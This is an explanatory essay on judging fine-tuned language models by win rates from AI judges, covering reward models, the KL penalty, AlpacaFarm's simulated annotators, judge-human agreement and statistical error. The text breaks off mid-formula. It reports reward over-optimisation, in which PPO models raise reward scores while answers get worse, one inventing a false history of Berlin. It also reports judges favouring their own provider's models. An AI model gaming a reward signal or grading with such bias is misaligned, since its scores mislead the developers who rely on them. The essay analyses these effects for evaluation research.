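# Simulated preference evaluation by model judges: what win rates against SFT and PPO baselines can and cannot establish

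## How a fine-tuned model is compared with its baseline

Simulated preference evaluation compares two language models without asking people. Both models answer the same prompts, and a third language model, the judge, picks the better answer to each. A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge picks its answer. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example answers, and developers then apply proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. In one comparison, judges preferred the PPO model's answer to that of the SFT model it was trained from on 58% of the test prompts.

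The 58% figure comes from Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*. It might mean that reinforcement learning made the answers better, or merely longer, and we can't tell which from the figure alone. The same researchers also trained a model whose reward depended only on the length of its answers, and that model won 56% of its comparisons with the SFT model.

### From pretrained model to PPO model

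A language model fresh from pretraining has learned to predict the next word across a huge body of text, and it does little more than continue the text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model that responds to "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals. Supervised fine-tuning addresses this by training the model, still through next-word prediction, on prompts paired with good answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that set the pattern for the whole procedure, used about 13,000 prompts for this step, with answers written by hired contractors.

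Imitation training uses one good answer per prompt, so it provides no information about which of the model's own answers are better than others. To collect that information, the SFT model produces two or more answers to a prompt and a person marks the one they prefer. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to rank between four and nine answers at once, which is efficient because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. The experiment behind the 58% figure used an existing set of 19,600 such comparisons, in which people had chosen between answers to open-ended questions.

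These pairs then serve to train a reward model: a language model altered so that it outputs a single number, a score, for any answer to any prompt. The link between scores and choices is a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

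Two answers with equal reward scores each have a 50% predicted probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 3 and 2 give the same probability as scores of 103 and 102, and a single score has no meaning on its own. Training adjusts the reward model to assign high probability to the choices people made. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the preferred answer. This loss is 0.31 if the reward model gave that answer 73%, and 1.31 if it gave it 27%.

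Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on contractors whose choices were not used in training, and the models predicted the preferred answer 69.6% of the time. This is well above chance, but models with this accuracy could still give many bad answers high scores.

PPO comes last. It starts from the SFT model, has it answer a batch of prompts, scores the answers with the reward model and changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Then it repeats. What it tries to make as large as possible, on average over prompts x and the model's own answers y, is

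$$r(x, y) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi_{\text{PPO}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here r is the reward score, and each π is the probability that a model gives answer y to prompt x. The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

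Suppose training has made an answer 1,000 times as likely as it was under the SFT model. The penalty is λ times the natural logarithm of 1,000 (about 6.9). At λ = 0.04, the standard setting of Singhal and colleagues, the penalty is 0.28. If the answer's reward is 0.5 higher than that of the alternatives, the gain exceeds the penalty. At λ = 0.12, a stricter setting they also tried, the penalty is 0.83, which exceeds the gain.

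The penalty keeps the new model close to the SFT model because the reward model learned from the SFT model's kind of answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this keeps the new model within the range where the reward model is accurate, and also stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Past that range, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse, which is called over-optimisation. Lambert lists symptoms such as repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematics that is easy to follow but ends in a badly wrong result. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method Rafailov and colleagues introduce, learns from the same pairs without a separate reward model.

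The full sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. As of 2026, it is one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and leading models go through many rounds of training. Singhal and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model and a single round. This simple setup is convenient because very little separates the two models being compared.

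### One prompt, two answers, one choice

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) published a pair of answers that illustrates what a judge compares. The prompt asks for the five most common causes of stress. The SFT model named work, money, relationships, health and family in one sentence. The PPO model listed five causes and explained each in a sentence, mentioning deadlines, debt, poor diet and so on. A judge receives the prompt and both answers and outputs a label for one of them. When researchers write that a judge "prefers" an answer, they mean only that it output the label for that answer.

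The judge and the reward model are easy to confuse because both rate answers. The reward model scores single answers during training, and PPO updates the policy to raise those scores. The judge compares pairs of answers only after training. A model can therefore gain a lot of reward and still win very few of the judge's comparisons.

One choice says little, so researchers repeat the comparison over a set of prompts and average. Take five prompts, with one tie:

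| Prompt | Judge's choice | PPO model | SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PPO model | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | SFT model | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | PPO model | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Tie | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | PPO model | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 3.5 | 1.5 |

If the tie counts as half a win for each model, the PPO model's win rate is 3.5 out of 5, or 70%, and the SFT model's is 30%. If the tie counts for neither, the PPO model gets 60% and the SFT model 20%, and the two no longer add up to 100%. If the tied prompt is dropped, the PPO model gets 75%. Because the same five judgements can produce all three figures, it is worth checking how each paper counts ties before comparing win rates across papers.

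Some judges give a probability instead of a verdict, which makes ties unnecessary. In AlpacaEval, the judge outputs the probability that it prefers the new model's answer, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. A near toss-up of 0.52 adds 0.52 of a win. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a correction to this benchmark, names two properties that any win rate should have. A model compared with itself should score 50%, and swapping the two models should change a score of x% to (100 − x)%. Counting a tie as half a win satisfies both.

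Singhal and colleagues report in one place that PPO scores 58% against SFT, and in another that SFT scores 42% against PPO. Because of the second property, these are the same result. Their test set had 500 prompts, so the PPO model won the equivalent of about 290 and the SFT model about 210. PPO's score is eight points above the break-even point of 50%. On roughly two prompts in five, the judge chose the answer of the SFT model, which had not been trained with reinforcement learning.

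### Three baselines for three questions

A win rate compares two models, so what it measures depends on which model is the baseline.

Comparing a PPO model with its SFT baseline tests whether the reinforcement learning helped. The PPO model begins as a copy of the SFT model, so any difference between them arose during that training. This holds only if the baseline is the model that PPO started from. Ouyang and colleagues compared models of several sizes with one 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which they chose because its performance was near the middle of the group. This comparison tested the effect of training for their largest PPO model, but for their smallest, with 1.3 billion parameters, it mixed that effect with the effect of being over 100 times smaller.

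Researchers who already have a working PPO model usually want to know whether a change to the training recipe improves it, so the standard PPO model is the natural baseline. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the KL penalty from 0.04 to 0.12, the new model scored 45% against standard PPO on the question-answering prompts. According to the judge's preferences, the change made the model worse. The 45% does not show whether the new model still beats the SFT model.

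The third kind of baseline is a fixed model from outside the experiment. Comparing each of 120 models on a leaderboard with one such baseline takes 120 match-ups, while comparing every model with every other takes 7,140. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a simulator for research on preference training, used OpenAI's Davinci003 as its baseline. According to its model judges, the PPO model had a win rate of 46.8% against Davinci003 and the SFT model had 36.7%. Both lost more often than they won, but the ten-point gap still ranks PPO above SFT. The later AlpacaEval leaderboard also used a fixed external baseline, the stronger GPT-4 Turbo, with 805 fixed instructions.

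The win rates of 46.8% and 58% don't show that the first PPO model was worse, because the opponents and prompts were different. A stronger baseline lowers every win rate even when the models under test stay the same.

### Why models took over the judging

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as judges, gave them a screening test and detailed instructions, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Few academic groups could afford to do that every time they changed a setting.

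In AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues put the price of 1,000 comparisons at $300 for crowdworkers and $12 for their model judges, which is 25 times cheaper. A variant of the judges for labelling training data cost $6 per 1,000. Human labels for the 10,000 training pairs cost $3,000, which a project pays once, but it pays for evaluation again with each new model. Comparing one model with the baseline on the 805 instructions costs $242 with people and just under $10 with the judges. Because every training run has several settings to tune, 50 versions of a model is not many to test, and testing them would cost about $12,100 with people or $480 with judges.

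Speed matters about as much. Stanford CRFM estimated that a complete simulated run, from preference labels to evaluation, takes 24 hours and $200, while collecting feedback from crowdworkers can take weeks and cost thousands of dollars. Simulated evaluation is also easier to repeat than evaluation by crowdworkers, who can't be rehired in the same frame of mind. A second group can send the same prompts to the same judge as long as its provider keeps the model available.

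The price gap has since widened. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while a judgement from a leading model costs under one cent, a difference of at least a hundredfold. As a rule of thumb, he treats human labels as noisy but unbiased, and model labels as consistent but biased. Collecting more comparisons averages out noise but does not remove bias.

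## Simulated preferences and how well they match human ones

A simulated preference is a model judge's choice between two answers, used in place of a person's. In AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues treat both kinds of choice as partly random. Given a prompt x and answers y₀ and y₁, a person picks answer z with probability p_human(z | x, y₀, y₁), and the simulator picks it with probability p_sim(z | x, y₀, y₁). The simulator is useful to the extent that p_sim can replace p_human.

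Researchers who report that a judge matches humans may mean that it picks the same answer as people on individual pairs, that it ranks models or training methods in the same order, or that it gives a particular model the same gain over its baseline that people would. One of these can be true when another is false. Suppose people prefer model A's answer to model B's on 60 of 100 prompts, and the judge agrees with them on 65 of the 100. If its 35 disagreements are spread evenly over the prompts, A wins about 53 comparisons (65% of 60 plus 35% of 40), so the order is right but A's lead is smaller. If all 35 fall on prompts where people chose A, A wins only 25 and the order reverses. If they all fall on prompts where people chose B, A wins 95. We therefore can't infer much about the win rate from 65% agreement unless we know which model the disagreements favour.

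### How AlpacaFarm simulates annotators

AlpacaFarm is a useful test because it has both human and simulated labels for the same task. Its SFT model is LLaMA 7B, a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 10,000 instructions with example answers. The SFT model wrote pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions. Crowdworkers labelled these pairs for one version of the experiment, and the simulator labelled them for the other. PPO used 20,000 further instructions, which needed no labels.

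The simulator is a pool of 13 annotators, each an OpenAI model with a prompt. Five run on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on the older Davinci003. The prompts differ in how many worked examples they contain, how many pairs the model judges at once and what format it answers in. One GPT-4 prompt tells the model to prefer long answers, and another tells it to prefer short ones. The simulator varies the annotator from pair to pair, as a crowdsourcing project would. It also randomises the order of the two answers, because the models too often picked whichever came first.

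For training labels, the simulator also flips 25% of the choices. It replaces half of all labels with a coin toss, and half of those tosses match the choice the annotator would have made. Because only half the labels require a model call, training labels cost half as much as evaluation labels.

Evaluation uses the same 13 annotators without the flips. Flipping would not change the ranking of models, only compress it. If a model's true win rate is w, a win survives with probability 0.75 and a loss becomes a win with probability 0.25, so the expected win rate is

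$$0.75w + 0.25(1 - w) = 0.25 + 0.5w$$

Every win rate would move halfway towards 50%, so a model at 60% would drop to 55% and one at 40% would rise to 45%. Real differences between models would then be harder to detect.

The 805 evaluation instructions come from five public test sets. Dubois and colleagues compared them with 200 instructions that real users had typed into a public demo, and the simulated win rates of 11 systems on the two sets were closely correlated (R² = 0.97). This supports the choice of instructions but not the choice of judge, because the same simulator produced both sets of win rates. Four of the 13 annotators used Davinci003, which also produced the baseline answers, and the developers found that simulated annotators favour answers from their own model.

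### Why the training labels contain noise

Dubois and colleagues deliberately added noise to a quarter of the labels because clean labels gave the wrong picture of over-optimisation. They did this even though a single GPT-4 prompt already agreed with people about as often as the whole pool did.

The researchers compared PPO with two simpler methods. Best-of-n draws n answers from the SFT model and returns the one with the highest reward score. Expert iteration fine-tunes the SFT model on answers selected this way. More PPO steps or a larger n raises the reward score, so the researchers could increase these and plot the win rate against the average reward for each method.

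With human labels and human judges, win rates rose and then fell. PPO peaked after 40 to 80 steps of a 390-step run. The noisy simulator reproduced this pattern. When a single GPT-4 prompt did both the labeling and the judging, win rates kept rising, and best-of-1024 finished well ahead of PPO. With people in both roles, PPO won 55.1% of its comparisons with Davinci003 and best-of-1024 won 50.7%. A researcher who relied on the single prompt would have trained for too long and wrongly chosen best-of-1024 over PPO.

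The proposed explanation is that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which has more errors for training to exploit. Dubois and colleagues measured inconsistency as how often one annotation differed from the majority of other annotations of the same pair. The rate was 0.35 for people and only 0.10 for the GPT-4 prompt, whose choices a reward model could learn easily. For the pool, the rate was 0.26 without flips and 0.43 with them.

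A further best-of-n experiment tested whether over-optimisation came from using multiple annotators or from the flips. The 13 annotators without flips showed no over-optimisation, while the single GPT-4 prompt with flips seemed to show it, so the effect came mostly from the flips. The researchers tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and kept the lowest one that made the win rate fall. Since they chose the rate to get this result, the matching curves are weak evidence that the simulator resembles people in other ways.

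### Agreement on pairs and agreement on rankings

The simulated annotators agreed with the majority vote of three people on 65% of individual pairs, and a fourth person, left out of the vote, agreed with it on 66%. Both figures are low, given that guessing would get 50%, but the answers in many pairs were hard to rank. The crowdworkers rated one answer as only slightly better in about 18% of their labels.

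The simulator and the people can have equal agreement rates and still make different mistakes. Dubois and colleagues also compared the majority vote of four simulated annotators with the majority vote of four people, and the two differed on 38% of pairs. Voting removes much of the random variation between annotators. Some of the remaining gap is noise in the human vote, but some must be a consistent difference in what the two groups prefer.

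The results for rankings look much better:

| Model | Simulated win rate (%) | Human win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0 | 69.8 |
| ChatGPT | 61.4 | 52.9 |
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| SFT on 52,000 examples | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| SFT on 10,000 examples | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| Davinci001 | 24.4 | 32.5 |
| LLaMA 7B | 11.3 | 6.5 |

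Binary FeedME continues supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answer of each pair. For binary FeedME, PPO, best-of-1024 and expert iteration, the simulated column shows results for models built with simulated labels and the human column shows results for models built with human labels, so the two PPO figures belong to different models. In each of the other rows, both columns show results for the same model.

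Dubois and colleagues summarise the table with a Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical. For n models whose positions differ by d places, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Here only two pairs of neighbouring models swap places, ChatGPT with PPO and the two SFT models with each other. Each swap adds 2 to the sum of squared rank differences, so the rank correlation for these ten models is 1 − 24/990, or 0.98, as Dubois and colleagues report.

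Easy cases raise this figure somewhat. Any reasonable judge would put GPT-4 at the top and LLaMA 7B, which had no instruction training, at the bottom. Without the four models that the researchers had not trained, the correlation falls to 0.94. The two rankings of the remaining six models differ by one swap, and a second would have lowered the correlation to 0.89. All six also started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, and the instructions were simple and single-turn. I would trust this result to separate PPO from Binary FeedME, but not to separate two methods a point or two apart.

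### A gain that people did not see

PPO gained 10.1 points over SFT in simulation, and 10.8 with human labels and human judges. These gains are for two different models, so their similarity doesn't show that the simulated judge measured the gain correctly. Checking the judge's figure requires having people rate the outputs of the model trained in simulation.

Dubois and colleagues did this too, again with Davinci003 as the baseline:

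| Model | Human win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| PPO with human labels | 55 |
| PPO with labels from one GPT-4 prompt | 50 |
| SFT | 44 |
| PPO with noisy simulated labels | 43 |

People judged the model trained in the standard simulator to be no better than the SFT model it started from. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so sampling error could explain the one-point drop in the human evaluation, but it is far too small to explain the ten-point gain in simulation.

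The comparison depends on the 43% and the 46.8% describing the same model, which is likely but not certain. The 43% is for the best PPO model trained on noisy simulated labels, taken at step 40, though the conference version of the paper just calls it the best model. The 46.8% is for a PPO model trained on the same kind of labels, but neither version gives its step number. If the two figures come from different steps of the run, that could explain part of the gap.

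Assuming they are the same model, the judge scored the SFT model 7.6 points lower than people did (36.7% against 44.3%) and the PPO model about 4 points higher (46.8% against 43%). As a result, the judge showed a gain of about ten points from PPO, while people showed none. A likely reason is that the same 13 simulated annotators supplied the training labels and judged the result. Training could therefore raise the win rate by favoring anything those annotators liked, even if people didn't.

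Dubois and colleagues instead emphasise the noise. They describe a trade-off in which a simulator that imitates human inconsistency more faithfully also trains worse models. The 50% win rate of the model trained on consistent GPT-4 labels supports this, although it was five points below that of the model trained on human labels.

They recommend using the simulator to choose a method, then retraining with that method on human labels. They don't present it as a way to measure a finished model. The best KL penalty strength was 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones, so a researcher can carry over the choice of PPO but has to tune it again.

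The 0.98 correlation concerns methods retrained on human labels, so a developer who trains on simulated labels, evaluates with a simulated judge and releases the resulting model can't use it to support that model's win rate. A higher win rate also doesn't show that the answers became more accurate. When asked who made Berlin, the SFT model answered that the German people did. The PPO model trained in simulation produced a long history in which tribes called the Tubal and Jabal arrived around 2300 BC and the Romans renamed the city "Berlinium". Dubois and colleagues could not tell whether their training had improved the models' knowledge.

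### Two other early tests

Rafailov and colleagues ran a small human study to check the GPT-4 judgements behind their DPO results, using summaries of Reddit posts. The baseline was a PPO model at temperature 0, its best setting (temperature controls how random a model's output is). They compared it with a DPO model, an SFT model and the same PPO model at temperature 1, chosen to cover a wide range of quality. Twenty-five volunteers, mostly Stanford computer science students, each judged 25 pairs of summaries. Each pair had two raters in the DPO and PPO comparisons and one in the SFT comparison.

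GPT-4 judged the pairs with two prompts. With the simple prompt, it had to pick the summary that better covered the most important points. The concise prompt added that a summary should leave out unimportant details and be "both precise and concise". The researchers wrote the concise prompt because GPT-4 with the simple one favoured longer, more repetitive summaries than people did.

| Compared with PPO at temperature 0 | DPO | SFT | PPO at temperature 1 |
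|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgements | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate, people (%) | 58 | 43 | 17 |
| Win rate, simple prompt (%) | 47 | 27 | 13 |
| Win rate, concise prompt (%) | 54 | 32 | 12 |
| Agreement of simple prompt with people (%) | 70 | 77 | 86 |
| Agreement of concise prompt with people (%) | 67 | 79 | 85 |
| Agreement between people (%) | 65 | not measured | 87 |

Human raters and the model judge, under both prompts, ranked the three models in the same order. On the paper's most important question, whether DPO beats PPO, people favored DPO by 58% to 42%. The judge favored PPO with the simple prompt and DPO with the concise prompt, which adds one instruction.

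The simple prompt nonetheless agreed with people more often on individual DPO pairs, at 70% against 67% for the concise prompt. The figures imply that, with the simple prompt, GPT-4 chose PPO where people chose DPO in about 20 of every 100 judgements, and did the reverse in about 10. With the concise prompt, the counts were about 18 and 15, which is more disagreement in total, but most of it cancels out in the win rate. Choosing the prompt with the higher pair agreement would therefore have given a worse estimate of the win rate.

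The best-known agreement figure comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions on subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers. On the first part of each question, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, while two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. People often cite these numbers as proof that a strong judge is as good as a person.

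The 85% excludes ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. With these included, agreement falls to 66%, compared with 63% between people. Random guessing would get 33%, because there are now three possible verdicts. The 85% is based on 859 votes and the 66% on 1,343, so the 85% excludes more than a third of the votes, many of them probably hard cases.

Agreement also depended on how closely matched the models were, ranging from about 70% for the closest pairs to nearly 100% for the most unequal. A PPO model that beats its SFT baseline 58% of the time is a close match, so the 70% is a better estimate of agreement for that comparison than the 85%.

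Even high agreement may not mean that the judge assessed the content. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a predictor that used only the surface form of the answers, and it reproduced 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes. They also edited scientific claims and asked seven newer judges whether the claims went beyond their evidence. The judges kept the same verdict after 94.5% of the edits that should have made no difference, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that changed the right answer.

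### Current judges, and what happens when the judge changes

The models used in these early tests are long out of date, and some recent results look good. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) tested a judge of written arguments against 288 online participants. The judge agreed with the human majority 72.0% of the time, while pairs of participants agreed only 56.0% of the time. This comparison favors the judge, because a majority is easier to agree with than one person. A fairer test left out each participant in turn and compared how closely the judge and that participant matched the rest. The judge did at least as well as the participant 84.1% of the time.

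The results are less encouraging on Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested judges on about 2,000 of these votes, and the best judge matched 74.2% of them. That judge was not the best on any of their other three datasets. Larger judges were also not always more accurate. Replacing the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 with the 32-billion-parameter version raised accuracy from 62.5% to 68.8% on Arena but lowered it from 77.9% to 76.9% on PandaLM, another set of human judgements.

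*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) is the most direct test of replacing the judge. Han and Kim had five current judges each re-decide 4,000 Arena comparisons among nine models, with the answers shown in both orders. If a judge's choice changed with the order, they recorded a tie for that judge.

They measured agreement on single comparisons with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For rankings they used Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Nine models form 36 pairs, so we can convert each tau into a number of reversed pairs:

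| Judge | Kappa with human votes | Tau with human ranking | Pairs of models reversed (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

The kappas are low for every judge, though the method makes agreement look lower than it is. The sample contained only votes with a winner, so every tie from a judge counted as a disagreement, and between 12% and 22% of the verdicts were ties. Each comparison also had only one vote, from a user who may have chosen carelessly. Disagreements in the rankings are harder to attribute to the method, because the rankings average over many votes. Two judges' rankings were close to the human ranking, and one judge's was barely related to it. Han and Kim predicted a median tau above 0.8 before they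 collected the results, but it was 0.67.

The larger Claude models matched the voters' preferences less closely than the small one did. They may have given more weight to correctness and less to presentation. If so, their verdicts could be better than the voters', but the study did not test this. GPT-6 Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result.

Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite all scored models from their own provider higher than voters did. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine models, while the Opus and Sonnet judges ranked it fourth. Arena (2026), which runs the voting site, found in its own analysis that judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. A PPO model and its SFT baseline come from the same base model, so a judge's bias toward a provider's style should affect both about equally. The bias can directly change the win rate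 against an external baseline such as Davinci003.

In other experiments, changing the judge made little difference. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to pick the winning answers, and its verdicts had a kappa of 0.77 with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.71 with those of Claude Sonnet 4. Agreement probably depends partly on how far apart the answers are. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) argue that closely matched pairs cause both a judge's inconsistency and its disagreement with people. They add that these pairs often matter least for recovering a ranking, which is reassuring for a leaderboard with a wide spread of models but less so for an experiment that compares only two closely matched ones.

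Judges that agree with each other can still disagree with people. Han and Kim describe an Arena analysis in which twelve judges decided 1,460 comparisons. When all twelve chose the same answer, the human voter had chosen it only 60.6% of the time. Asking the same judge repeatedly helps even less. Yang and colleagues tested the smallest Qwen3 judge on a deliberately difficult test set. Taking a majority vote over five answers instead of using one raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because it kept making the same mistakes.

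Han and Kim tested whether a second judge from another provider could catch the first judge's wrong conclusions. They used 23 pairs of models for which the human votes gave a clear winner. Haiku and Flash-Lite each found the right winner in 22 pairs and got the same one wrong, so checking one against the other caught no errors. GPT-6 Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on 7. Requiring Haiku to agree removed most of Luna's errors but left conclusions for only 8 pairs, 7 of them right. Without human votes, a researcher would see two judges agreeing in either case and could not tell a good pair of judges from a bad one. Han and Kim recommend first collecting a small set of human labels for the task to find out which judge to use.

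## What a win rate estimates and how far it can be off

A win rate is an estimate of a probability. Take a prompt at random, let models A and B each answer it once, and show both answers to the judge. The probability that the judge picks A's answer is

$$p = \mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{judge prefers } y_A \text{ to } y_B \mid x)\big], \qquad x \sim D,\; y_A \sim \pi_A(\cdot \mid x),\; y_B \sim \pi_B(\cdot \mid x)$$

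where 𝔼 is the average, D is the distribution that the prompts come from, and π_A and π_B are the distributions of answers that the two models give to a prompt. A tie counts as one half. The value of p depends on the judge, the prompts, both models and the settings, such as temperature, at which they generate answers. Put a randomly chosen person in the judge's place and the same formula gives the human win rate, θ. Papers that use a model judge report an estimate of p, but readers usually want to know θ.

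*Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives a formal argument for evaluating models by win rate. It requires a measure to follow the recorded preferences and to weight answers by how often the model produces them. The paper proves that, with preference data alone, only a win rate against some fixed comparison model, or a rescaled version of that win rate, meets both requirements. Accuracy at ranking stored pairs of answers, a common alternative, does not meet the second, because the model may almost never write the stored answers.

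### Margins and Elo points

A win rate counts a narrow win the same as an overwhelming one. Suppose people could score every answer from 0 to 10, and the SFT baseline scores 6 on every prompt. Model C scores 6.1 on 58% of prompts and 5.9 on the rest. Model D scores 9 on 58% of prompts and 1 on the rest, where it makes things up. If the judge always picks the higher-scoring answer, both models have a win rate of 58%. But C's average score is 6.02, barely above the baseline, and D's is 5.64, below it. A user who can spot and discard bad answers might still prefer D, while a user who has to rely on every answer would be better off with the baseline. Even with a perfect judge and a million prompts, the win rate would not distinguish C from D.

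Leaderboards often convert win rates to Elo points, a scale from chess on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

$$\text{Elo lead} = 400 \log_{10} \frac{p}{1-p}$$

A win rate of 58% corresponds to a lead of about 56 Elo points, or a score difference of 0.32 in the Bradley-Terry formula used for reward models. The conversion adds no information about how much better the winning responses were. It also assumes that each model has a single strength that holds against every opponent, which is false if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

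### Error from prompts and training runs

A test set is only a sample of the prompts that a model might face. If each comparison ends in a win or a loss, the standard error of a win rate over n prompts is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A 58% win rate on 500 prompts has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 54% to 62%, or from 28 to 85 Elo points. Halving the interval's width would take 2,000 prompts. If the judge gives probabilities instead of verdicts, the standard deviation of those probabilities replaces √(p(1 − p)) in the standard error formula, where p is the win rate, and the interval is usually narrower.

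The uncertainty in the gap between two win rates depends on how often the models win and lose on the same prompts. Suppose two PPO variants win 58% and 54% of their comparisons with the same SFT model on the same 500 prompts. If we treat the two results as independent, the interval for the four-point gap runs from −2 to 10 points. But with shared prompts and baseline answers, the variants probably won and lost on many of the same prompts. Say both won on 46% of prompts, both lost on 34%, only the first won on 12%, and only the second won on 8%. The gap then comes entirely from the 100 prompts where their results differed, which split 60 to 40, and the interval narrows to roughly 0 to 8 points.

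The paired bootstrap makes this adjustment without a formula. The researcher keeps all results for a prompt together in one row, draws 500 rows at random with replacement, and recomputes the gap. After repeating this several thousand times, the researcher takes the middle 95% of the gaps as the interval. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, also resampled whole prompts because answers to the same prompt are not independent.

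The bootstrap works less well on small test sets. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) measured the coverage of many kinds of interval, which is how often they contain the true value and should be 95% for a 95% interval. On paired win-or-lose results, no bootstrap method reached its stated coverage, even with 100 items. For small samples, Arawjo recommends intervals with explicit formulas, such as the Wilson interval for a single rate.

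All of these intervals treat the two models as fixed, so they show how much the win rate might change with different prompts, but not how much it might change if the researchers reran PPO with a different random seed. That variation can be large. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the seed. Two runs scored near 76 and the third scored 68.7, a bigger spread than any change of data or recipe in the paper produced. The paper estimates that confirming its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per condition.

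The variation between seeds can also be small. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trained a model to describe its own internal activations in words and measured the gain from DPO over SFT separately for five seeds. One score rose by 0.089 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.010 between seeds.

A single training run can't show which of these cases applies. If the win rate varied across PPO runs with a standard deviation of three points, the interval around 58% would widen to about 51% to 65%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, advises researchers to state which sources of randomness their intervals cover.

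### Error from the judge

More prompts and more training runs do not close the gap between p and θ, because that gap comes from the judge's mistakes. To see how it arises, suppose there are no ties and let

- θ be the share of prompts on which people prefer A's answer,
- q₁ be the probability that the judge picks A when people prefer A,
- q₀ be the probability that the judge picks B when people prefer B.

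The judge can pick A correctly, which happens on a share θ·q₁ of prompts, or by mistake, which happens on a share (1 − θ)(1 − q₀). Adding the two gives

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

The formula comes from medical testing, where θ is the share of people who have a disease, q₁ is the test's sensitivity and q₀ is its specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

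If a judge picks the human-preferred response 65% of the time, whichever model wrote it, the formula converts a human win rate of 60% to 53%, as calculated earlier. The margin above 50% shrinks from ten points to three.

Now suppose the judge favours long answers and A's answers are usually longer. It picks A on 70% of the prompts where people prefer A and on 40% of those where people prefer B. If people have no overall preference (θ = 50%), A's measured win rate is 0.50 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.55. The bias raises the win rate five points above its true value, even though the judge still agrees with people on 65% of prompts.

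Judge errors that favor neither model therefore shrink a measured gain, while errors that favor one model can create a gain that doesn't exist. A larger test set makes the second problem worse because it narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. Suppose the true win rate is 50% but the judge's errors raise the measured rate to 55%. The 95% interval runs from 50.6% to 59.4% with 500 prompts and from 54% to 56% with 10,000, so it excludes the true rate in both cases.

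We can also run the formula backwards. Each of these judges averages 65% accuracy over the two directions, and each has reported a win rate of 58%:

| q₁ | q₀ | Human win rate behind the reported 58% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 77% |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 60% |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 43% |

The same 58% could mean that people strongly prefer the PPO model or that they prefer the SFT model.

Rearranging the formula shows how the judge distorts differences between models:

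$$p = (q_0 + q_1 - 1)\,\theta + (1 - q_0)$$

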